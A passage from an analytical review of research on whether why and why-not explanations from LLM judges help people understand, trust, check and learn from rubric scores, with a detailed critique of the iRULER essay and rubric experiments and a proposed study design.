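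The same two LLMs also acted as the readers, with no human participants, and made all 2,730 judgements in the study's five experiments. In the placebo experiment, they estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always received the forecast, its inputs and the SHAP values, along with either no explanation, the right explanation or one written for a different week.

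| Text shown | Correct range | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence, but their data are less decisive. Confidence was significantly higher with the right explanation than with none (p = 0.002), while the increase with the placebo just missed significance (p = 0.051). The two explanations didn't differ significantly from each other, but that doesn't prove they had the same effect. In a separate experiment with the same task, adding the right explanation to the same data didn't significantly raise confidence.

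None of the five experiments showed a significant overall gain in accuracy, but a small gain remains possible. Given apparently the same information, the LLMs chose the correct range 39.2% of the time in one experiment and 47.9% in another, so differences of a few points mean little. In the experiment on learning, the LLMs studied five forecasts with or without explanations, then judged a new forecast without an explanation. The odds of a correct answer were 1.86 times as high after studying with explanations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.75 to 4.61.

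The clearest effect of the explanations was to make the LLMs worse at recognizing unreliable forecasts. The researchers changed the inputs so that past consumption looked far too low for winter or far too high for summer, then asked the LLMs whether the resulting forecasts were reliable. The LLMs recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations had described the distorted inputs as if they made sense. On the original forecasts, explanations slightly raised the share that the LLMs correctly accepted, from 95.0% to 98.3%, so a test without distorted inputs would have missed the problem.

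An LLM judge's explanation could mislead a teacher in the same way. Suppose an upload error cuts off the last two paragraphs of an essay, and the judge gives it a 2 for organization because it ends abruptly. The explanation would be accurate for the text the judge received. A teacher who saw only the score might wonder why a good student got a 2 and open the file, but a plausible explanation could keep the teacher from checking.

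It's not known whether people would react like the two LLMs. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people are even more susceptible to fluent text. They cite experiments by Shymanski and colleagues in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on, and work by Spillner and colleagues in which people's stated trust didn't match how much they relied on a system.

This makes helpfulness ratings hard to interpret, including ratings of LLM judges' explanations. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), 15 IBM employees, mostly engineers and researchers, wrote criteria for an LLM judge, which then evaluated summaries, emails and chatbot answers and explained its verdicts. The participants rated the explanations more helpful when the judge assessed each text on its own than when it compared two texts. Their trust in the judge didn't differ significantly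 between the two methods.

That is mildly encouraging for rubrics, but the study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone predict a verdict or find a mistake. One participant said they didn't fully trust the judge at first and that the explanations had helped. Another said the judge was more accurate than they were at applying their own criterion and had revealed gaps in their quick assessment. We can't tell from a rating whether the judge caught something they had missed or a fluent explanation led them to abandon a correct judgement.

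### Court judges and changes that never happened

Counterfactual explanations seem well suited to revealing an unreliable system, because they show how easily its output changes. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) tested this with eight sitting judges from two US states. The judges already worked with the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. A second step converts these ratings into a recommendation, which in the study ranged from A, the least restrictive, to F.

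The court judges read about invented defendants, saw the recommendation and decided on release conditions while thinking aloud. They then saw the counterfactual explanation, which listed single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or milder. For example, one more missed court date might have changed an A to a B. The researchers then asked the judges whether they wanted to revise their decision.

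At first, the court judges almost always mistook the changes for new facts about the defendant. Several were confused when one box listed changes that made the recommendation milder and another listed changes that made it stricter, because the two lists couldn't both be true. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the court judges disregarded them. One objected, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another kept the same decision and felt more convinced it was right.

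More training didn't lead participants to use the counterfactuals. After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation on what the counterfactuals meant and how a court judge might use them. Nearly all of the next four participants could then explain the counterfactuals well, but they didn't find them relevant to their decision.

The objection is reasonable, because a decision about a defendant should depend on what that defendant did, and a missed court date that never happened is no reason for stricter conditions. But the researchers meant the counterfactuals as information about the tool. If one missed court date moves the recommendation from B to E, the tool may be too sensitive to deserve much weight. Only one participant made this connection and said such a jump would raise doubts about the underlying calculation. The same participant could imagine asking at a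 hearing about a factor that had strongly influenced the recommendation.

The study can't show that counterfactuals never help court judges. It involved only eight people, who averaged 4.4 cases each and had announced a decision before they saw the explanation. Several also said they paid little attention to the tool in their daily work. The study had no correct answers to compare their decisions with, so even a change of mind wouldn't have shown an improvement.

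A student reads "with a transition before paragraph 4, this would be a 4" differently, because a student can add the transition. The teacher who has to approve the grade is in the court judges' position. The transition isn't there, so the teacher has no reason to change the 3. A counterfactual about a change that shouldn't affect the score would be more useful to the teacher. If replacing "twelve buses" with "a dozen buses" turned the 3 into a 4, the teacher would have good reason to doubt the score.

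A why-not explanation that cites the missing transition avoids the first misunderstanding because it describes the essay as written. A tool that also displays a revised essay should clearly mark it as hypothetical, or a teacher in a hurry could grade the revision.

### Accepting wrong answers

Explanations can increase over-reliance even when overall accuracy improves. In this constructed example, a teacher reviews an LLM judge's scores for 20 essays, 14 of which are correct:

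| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores accepted, out of 14 | 10 | 13 |
| Wrong scores accepted, out of 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Right decisions by the teacher, out of 20 | 13 | 14 |

With explanations, the teacher makes one more right decision overall, but approves five of the six wrong grades instead of three. The total improves only because most of the judge's scores are correct. With a less accurate judge, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the total.

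Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found this pattern in an experiment with 308 people who used LLM answers to factual questions. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the LLM cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

For rubric scores, the closest thing to a source is a quotation from the essay, placed next to the descriptor where the teacher can check it. The finding on inconsistencies is a reason not to remove contradictions from a judge's explanations. If the reasons for a 3 conflict with the reasons for rejecting a 4, the conflict may alert the teacher to a problem.

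Another way to reduce over-reliance is to present the case for more than one answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims using either a search engine or an LLM's explanations. Those who read the explanations worked faster than those who used the search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on wrong explanations. When the LLM explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, over-reliance fell, but participants still did not do significantly better than with the search engine.

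Si and colleagues call these two-sided explanations contrastive, but they differ from why-not explanations. A two-sided explanation of an essay's score would make the best case for a 3 and the best case for a 4, and leave the choice to the teacher. A why-not explanation would give reasons for the 3 and against the 4. Because it supports only one level, we can't assume it would reduce over-reliance in the same way. If the judge is wrong, it could even make the error more convincing by giving the teacher reasons to reject the correct level.

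Earlier experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people accept fewer wrong recommendations if they have to make their own decision before seeing the system's, but they also like the system less. A grading tool could have the teacher choose a level first and show the judge's score and reasons only if the two levels differ. The teacher's level would also serve as the foil, so the tool could explain why the judge gave, for example, a 3 rather than the teacher's 4.

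### Learning to decide without the system

Students eventually have to write well without a judge's help, so it also matters whether explanations improve people's own skills. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) studied this with 628 participants who chose the best exercise for fictional people.

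One of these people, Natalie, is 62, isn't very active and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates. The ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable, including that it is moderately intense and usually done in groups. The contrastive explanation starts with resistance training, which many people would choose. It includes the point that resistance training may build muscle better, but focuses on the one deciding advantage of pilates, which is that it does more for flexibility.

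The researchers compared five conditions:

- no help from the system
- an ordinary explanation
- a contrast with the choice that a separate model expected most people to make
- a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise
- a contrast with the participant's own choice, made before the recommendation appeared

Participants who saw a contrast with the choice the system expected them to make improved their own skill at the task significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the system's help were no less accurate. Participants who saw a contrast with the choice they had actually made showed similar learning and accuracy, but felt less competent and less independent than those who saw a contrast with the expected choice. The study covered only short-term learning.

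This is the best evidence that answering "why this rather than that?" teaches people more than listing reasons for a decision, but it doesn't show that contrasts help people notice wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues point out that seeing two options reduced over-reliance in some earlier studies, but that an explanation favouring one option might weaken this effect.

Their system also differs from an LLM judge in that it rated exercises with a scoring formula, which they had designed with an exercise expert. The formula determined which exercise was best and on which points two exercises differed. An LLM only put those points into words and added some common knowledge, so the contrast reflected real differences in how the system rated the two exercises. An LLM judge's why-not explanation may not reflect how the judge rated the two levels, so a student could learn a false lesson from a well-designed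 contrast.

The foil may matter too. Participants learned more from a contrast with the expected choice than with a random one, although the difference was only marginally significant. For an essay scored 3, a comparison with level 1 might be as uninformative as a random foil, since few students with a clearly ordered essay would expect a 1. A tool could compare the score with the level above by default, or ask students which level they expected. Asking would give the right foil for a student who expected a 2 and wants to know what went well.

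## Experiments with writers and rubric designers

The contrasts that helped people learn to choose exercises came from a system with a known scoring formula. Bai and colleagues instead tested explanations from an LLM judge, in two experiments with 84 people. They also watched six others write a rubric, use it and rewrite it.

### Revising essays with three kinds of feedback

The first experiment had 48 participants, all students aged 19 to 28 with native or fully proficient English. They didn't revise their own writing but argumentative essays by learners of English, about whether college students should have part-time jobs and whether restaurants should ban smoking. Each essay was about 200 words long and started at around 60 points out of 100. Bai and colleagues randomly assigned 16 people to each of three groups:

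| Group | Feedback on the essay | Help with revising |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Overall score and a general comment of two or three sentences | Chat box |
| Rubric | Overall score and a read-only rubric with the level for each criterion | Chat box |
| iRULER | The same rubric and scores, with why and why-not explanations | One-click revision toward a chosen level, with a reason for each edit |

In a one-hour session, participants first revised an essay on one topic without help. They then revised two essays on the other topic with their group's feedback, requesting new scores until they were satisfied. Finally, they revised another essay on the first topic, again without help.

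Two judges, both based on GPT-4.1, scored each essay five times. The rubric-based judge is the one built into iRULER. The text-based judge is the one that wrote the general comments, and it gives a single score from 0 to 100. The table shows the average gain on the essays that participants revised with feedback:

| Judge | Comment | Rubric | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
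| Rubric-based | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |

The iRULER group gained significantly more than the comment group according to both judges, but significantly more than the rubric group only according to the text-based judge. Bai and colleagues used a strict significance threshold of p = 0.002 because they made as many as 25 comparisons.

On the rubric-based scale, one extra level on all four criteria is worth 25 points. The iRULER group therefore gained about 1.2 levels per criterion and led the rubric group by about 0.3 levels. The iRULER group started near 60, so its gain of 30.8 left little room below 100, which may have hidden part of its lead.

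The iRULER group improved significantly more than the comment group on all four criteria (content, organization, vocabulary and language use), but more than the rubric group only on content and vocabulary. The experiment therefore doesn't show that iRULER improves organization or language use more than a rubric with scores does. The comment group went through the most rounds of revision, and Bai and colleagues describe the iRULER group as significantly more efficient.

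### Ratings, confidence and revising without help

Participants rated the feedback after each revision on a scale from −3 to +3. For helpfulness, iRULER averaged 2.3, the rubric 1.7 and the comment 1.5, and iRULER's lead over both was significant. For correctness, the averages were 2.2, 1.7 and 1.5, and only iRULER's lead over the comment was significant. Correctness meant how well the feedback matched the participants' goals, so a high rating doesn't show that the scores were accurate.

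The groups didn't differ significantly in how much control they felt they had. In their discussion, Bai and colleagues nevertheless report significant gains in users' agency, which these ratings don't support. Confidence in writing, reviewing, revising and using rubrics rose significantly more with iRULER than with the comment, but not significantly more than with the rubric alone.

To measure what people had learned, Bai and colleagues subtracted each person's gain on the first unaided essay from the gain on the last one:

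| Judge | Comment | Rubric | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | 4.17 | Not significantly below iRULER | 9.73 |
| Rubric-based | 4.19 | 6.33 | 9.66 |

The comment group's 4-point gain may come mostly from practice, since everyone had revised three essays by then and had already worked on that topic. The iRULER group improved by more than twice as much. This is the best evidence that the system taught people something, because GPT-4.1 made none of the edits to the last essay. But the test came at the end of the same session, and Bai and colleagues note that they didn't measure how long the improvement lasts.

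### Designing rubrics against a rubric for rubrics

In the second experiment, 36 people designed two rubrics from scratch, one for advertisements on social media and one for students' speeches. There were again three groups, with 12 people in each. The judge scored the drafts against a rubric for rubrics, which has three criteria. Criteria Alignment (30% of the total) covers whether the criteria measure what matters without overlapping, and Descriptive Language (30%) covers whether the wording names things a reader can observe. Level Distinction has the largest weight, 40%. In shortened form, its levels are:

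| Level | Level descriptor for Level Distinction |
|---|---|
| 4 | Every level has enough detail to distinguish it clearly from its neighbours. |
| 3 | Most levels are clearly distinct, but some may need minor interpretation. |
| 2 | Some adjacent levels are difficult to tell apart. |
| 1 | The levels are not distinct, so they can't separate better work from worse. |

A why-not explanation needs a boundary to cite, and a rubric at level 4 provides one. The ELLIPSE grammar scale would probably get a 2, since it describes one level as having "few" errors and the next as having "minimal" errors. The rubric from the essay experiment is somewhat better. For language use, it separates "several errors" from "frequent errors", which is vague, but it adds that errors at the higher level seldom obscure the meaning. A student can check that by asking someone to read the essay.

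Level Distinction covers only a rubric's wording. A more direct test would have several teachers grade the same essays with the rubric and count how often they choose the same level. Bai and colleagues didn't run such a test, so it isn't known whether the higher-scoring rubrics also produced more consistent grades or better explanations.

| Measure | Comment | Rubric | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score, text-based judge | 76.8 | 77.4 | 83.1 |
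| Final score, rubric-based judge | 78.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| Helpfulness of feedback | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Correctness of feedback | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The iRULER group's final scores were significantly higher than those of both other groups. On the rubric-based scale, the group led the rubric group by 6.6 points, less than the 10 points that one level of the Level Distinction criterion is worth. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three criteria alone, so the experiment can't show that iRULER helped people write more distinct levels. All three groups took about the same time.

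In this task, iRULER's how-to feature rewrote the whole rubric, and the user could adopt the new version with one click. Part of the iRULER group's lead may therefore come from GPT-4.1 scoring rubrics that it had written. No human rater scored the rubrics.

The rubric group, which saw a level for each criterion but no reasons, rated its feedback lower than the comment group did (1.1 versus 1.7). Bai and colleagues suggest that scores without explanations can frustrate people. A general comment at least contains some advice, but a designer who sees only a level of 2 has to work out what is wrong. However, they don't report whether the difference was significant, and in the essay experiment the rubric came out slightly ahead of the comment.

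### Writing a rubric, using it and rewriting it

Six volunteers tried the whole process in sessions of about 45 minutes. Each drafted a rubric for an advertisement, applied it to a sample text and revised it, then did the same for a kind of writing they chose, such as science fiction or technical documentation. They averaged 1.9 rounds of changes. Between the first version and the last, the rubrics' scores rose by 7.5 points and the texts' scores by 10.5.

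There was no comparison group, so these gains may have nothing to do with the explanations. The rise in the texts' scores is especially hard to interpret if the judge scored each text against the participant's latest rubric, because a participant could then have raised the score by loosening a descriptor, without changing the text.

The sessions are more useful for the problems they revealed. One participant noticed that iRULER's edits for organization also corrected grammar, and decided to narrow the criterion to structure. A student could hardly detect this fault from a score of 3, and it would undermine any explanation of that score. Another participant said that grading a text right after writing the rubric helped them spot the rubric's flaws.

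The same participant found the amount of information overwhelming. Judging the rubric and the essay at the same time "felt like my brain was splitting in two". A third described switching between the roles of teacher and editor as a burden.

### What participants said about the reasons

In the two larger experiments, several people said the reasons had shown them something new. One rubric designer hadn't noticed that two parts of the rubric overlapped and "only thought about it when they mentioned it". One writer preferred iRULER to Grammarly and QuillBot, two commercial writing tools, because those tools had changed the text without making clear why it got its score.

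Participants who were given no reasons wanted more detail. One writer in the rubric group hardly used the rubric because phrases such as "loose organization" were too general. Another moved her cursor between the descriptors of adjacent levels to decide what to revise next, making the comparison that a why-not explanation would have given her. If many writers can do this, explanations will add less to a good rubric than to a vague one.

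Too much feedback was also a problem. One rubric designer didn't know which of the many criteria to work on first. Another complained that iRULER's revisions fixed weaknesses by adding text, which the designer had to read and shorten again. A tool could reduce the reading by first explaining only why the most heavily weighted criterion didn't score one level higher, and showing the rest when the user asks for it.

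### How well the judge agreed with people

All the measured gains depend on GPT-4.1's scores, so Bai and colleagues checked the rubric-based judge. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently it scored 640 essays by English learners over five runs, and quadratic weighted kappa to compare its average scores with existing expert scores. Both statistics are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

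Two English writing tutors later rated 96 of the 192 essays from the revision experiment. Both rated the same 24 essays, and each rated another 36 alone. They used the same rubric as the judge and didn't know which group had produced each essay.

| Criterion | Judge's five runs (alpha) | Judge and experts, 640 essays (kappa) | Two tutors, 24 essays (alpha) | Judge and tutors, 96 essays (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
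| Content | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Organization | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Vocabulary | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Language use | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Total score | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The alpha of 0.95 shows only that the judge scores consistently, and a judge can make the same mistake five times. The kappa of 0.88 is much better evidence that the total scores reflect quality. But why and why-not explanations concern the level on one criterion, where the judge agreed less well with the tutors. The kappa of 0.58 for organization means that iRULER explained some levels the tutors would have disputed.

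Close overall agreement also doesn't rule out a bias in favour of one group. Suppose the total scores from the tutors and the judge had a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the judge had rated every essay from the iRULER group 7 points too high and otherwise matched the tutors exactly, kappa would still be about 0.95. Seven points is roughly iRULER's whole lead over the rubric group. The simplest check would be to compare the tutors' average scores for the three groups, but Bai and colleagues don't report them.

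Such a bias is plausible, because GPT-4.1 both wrote iRULER's revisions and scored the results. Length could be another source of bias. The essays began at about 200 words, and those the tutors rated were up to 310 words long. If iRULER's essays were the longest and the judge scored longer essays higher, length would explain some of the gain, although the tutors may also favour longer essays.

The text-based judge does little to reduce these problems, because it uses the same model and is instructed to consider the same four criteria before combining them into one score. Its agreement with the tutors was also lower, at 0.76. Yet iRULER's significant lead over the rubric group in essay revision appears only in this judge's scores. The lead over the comment group is better supported, because it is about twice as large and appears in both judges' scores.

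### Which part of iRULER deserves the credit

Even if every gain is real, the experiments can't show that why-not explanations caused it. Unlike the rubric group, the iRULER group had why explanations, why-not explanations and how-to revisions, all provided together. The rubric group could also get revisions, but only by writing a request in a chat box, and the edits came without reasons. A writer using iRULER could click once for a "level 4" version, accept the edits and raise the score without reading any explanation of the original level.

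Bai and colleagues logged how often people in the iRULER groups used each feature and asked how helpful it was, on a scale from −3 to +3:

| Feature | Essays: uses | Essays: helpfulness | Rubrics: uses | Rubrics: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 3.69 | 1.88 | 3.33 | 2.25 |
| Why not | 5.03 | 2.00 | 6.21 | 2.67 |
| How to | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.92 | 2.33 |

People opened why-not explanations most often in both experiments, so they clearly wanted them. However, each assessment has several rejected levels for every chosen one, and users must click on a rejected level before they can request a revision toward it, so some of these clicks may only have been to reach the how-to button. Writers found the revisions most helpful, while rubric designers preferred the why-not explanations. One writer said the rubric had been frustrating until the how-to revisions showed what to improve. The logs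 don't link the use of a feature to how much anyone gained.

The helpfulness ratings may also reflect the scores. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023) found in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust* that neither a general explanation of the scoring system nor a statement of its accuracy affected students' trust or motivation. The grade had a large influence, especially when it differed from what students expected. Writers in the iRULER group saw their scores rise the most, which could have made all the feedback seem more helpful and correct.

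Those explanations described the system as a whole rather than the reasons for one essay's grade, so the result doesn't show that why-not explanations leave trust unchanged. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a later study, found that telling people about the method used to explain an LLM's essay scores raised their trust. Neither result shows whether people understood a score.

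Bai and colleagues didn't measure that either. They argue that seeing the judge's reasoning helps users anticipate how it will evaluate a draft, but they didn't ask anyone in the experiments to predict a score. They could easily have asked each writer to guess the new level for organization before clicking "Get Assessment", then compared the guesses across the three groups. Better unaided revision is only indirect evidence that writers understand the judge, since a writer can learn from example revisions what a good essay looks like and still be wrong about how the judge will score it.

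The experiments also didn't test whether people notice wrong scores. The higher correctness ratings for iRULER could mean that its explanations helped people recognize accurate levels, or that they made inaccurate levels more convincing.

### An experiment that would isolate why-not explanations

Research on teachers' feedback shows how to compare the parts of such a package by giving some people only one part. Peltzer, Lira Lorca and colleagues (2025) gave 202 learners of English either a rubric with a sample text, comments written into their essays, both, or no extra feedback. All the groups improved. At the third of four measurements, the students with the rubric and sample text did better than those without extra feedback.

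An experiment on rubric explanations could use three groups that see the same essays, rubric and levels, all prepared in advance:

| Group | Explanation of the level |
|---|---|
| Level only | None |
| Why | Reasons for the chosen level |
| Why and why-not | The same reasons, plus reasons against each adjacent level |

No group would get how-to revisions. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of why explanations, and comparing the last two would show what why-not explanations add. The second group's why explanations should be as long as the third group's why and why-not explanations combined, because otherwise any difference between those groups could come from the amount of text.

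Some of the levels shown have to be wrong. The researchers could choose essays that several experienced teachers placed at the same level, show that level for half of them and an adjacent level for the rest, and have the judge write reasons for whichever level is shown. The judge may write less convincing reasons for a wrong level it was given than for its own mistakes, so the set should also include essays it scored wrongly.

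Participants would accept or reject each level, and the researchers would count correct and wrong levels separately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows why. In this study, people answered questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, with an AI's help. Adding the AI's probabilities to its answers raised the share of the AI's wrong answers that people overcame from 27.5% to 35.0%, but lowered their agreement with its correct answers from 62.5% to 55.0%. People had become more sceptical without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 48.5% without the probabilities and 47.0% with them.

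People who read LLM explanations did much better in that study. They answered 72.5% of the questions correctly and overcame wrong AI answers more often than any other group, though still less than half the time. Explanations can therefore help people detect errors, at least on questions where they can check each step of an argument.

For rubric levels, one summary measure would be

Balanced accuracy = (share of correct levels accepted + share of wrong levels rejected) / 2

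When correct and incorrect verdicts count equally, someone who accepts every verdict scores 50%, however accurate the judge is. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also gives equal weight to items that readers judge correctly without a justification and items they judge incorrectly without one. This can show whether justifications help on hard items or mislead people on easy ones. In the study, justifications didn't help 19 students check an LLM's answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification.

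Zhu and colleagues also used LLMs as readers and found that justifications from the most accurate models tended to be the least useful for spotting errors, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to recognize. A result with GPT-4.1 as the judge might therefore not hold for a newer model, so the experiment should include more than one judge.

Two further tasks would measure the other outcomes, prediction and learning. In the prediction task, participants would see an altered version of an essay and guess the judge's new level. Some alterations would repair the cited defect, and others would be control edits. In the learning task, participants would revise a new essay without the tool, and teachers who didn't know each participant's group would score the revision.

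The experiment would have to be much larger than iRULER's, which had 16 people per group for essays and 12 for rubrics. Suppose why-not explanations raise the share of wrong levels that people reject from 45% to 55%, and each person judges 12 wrong levels. If one person's answers are correlated at 0.1, the researchers would need about 70 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
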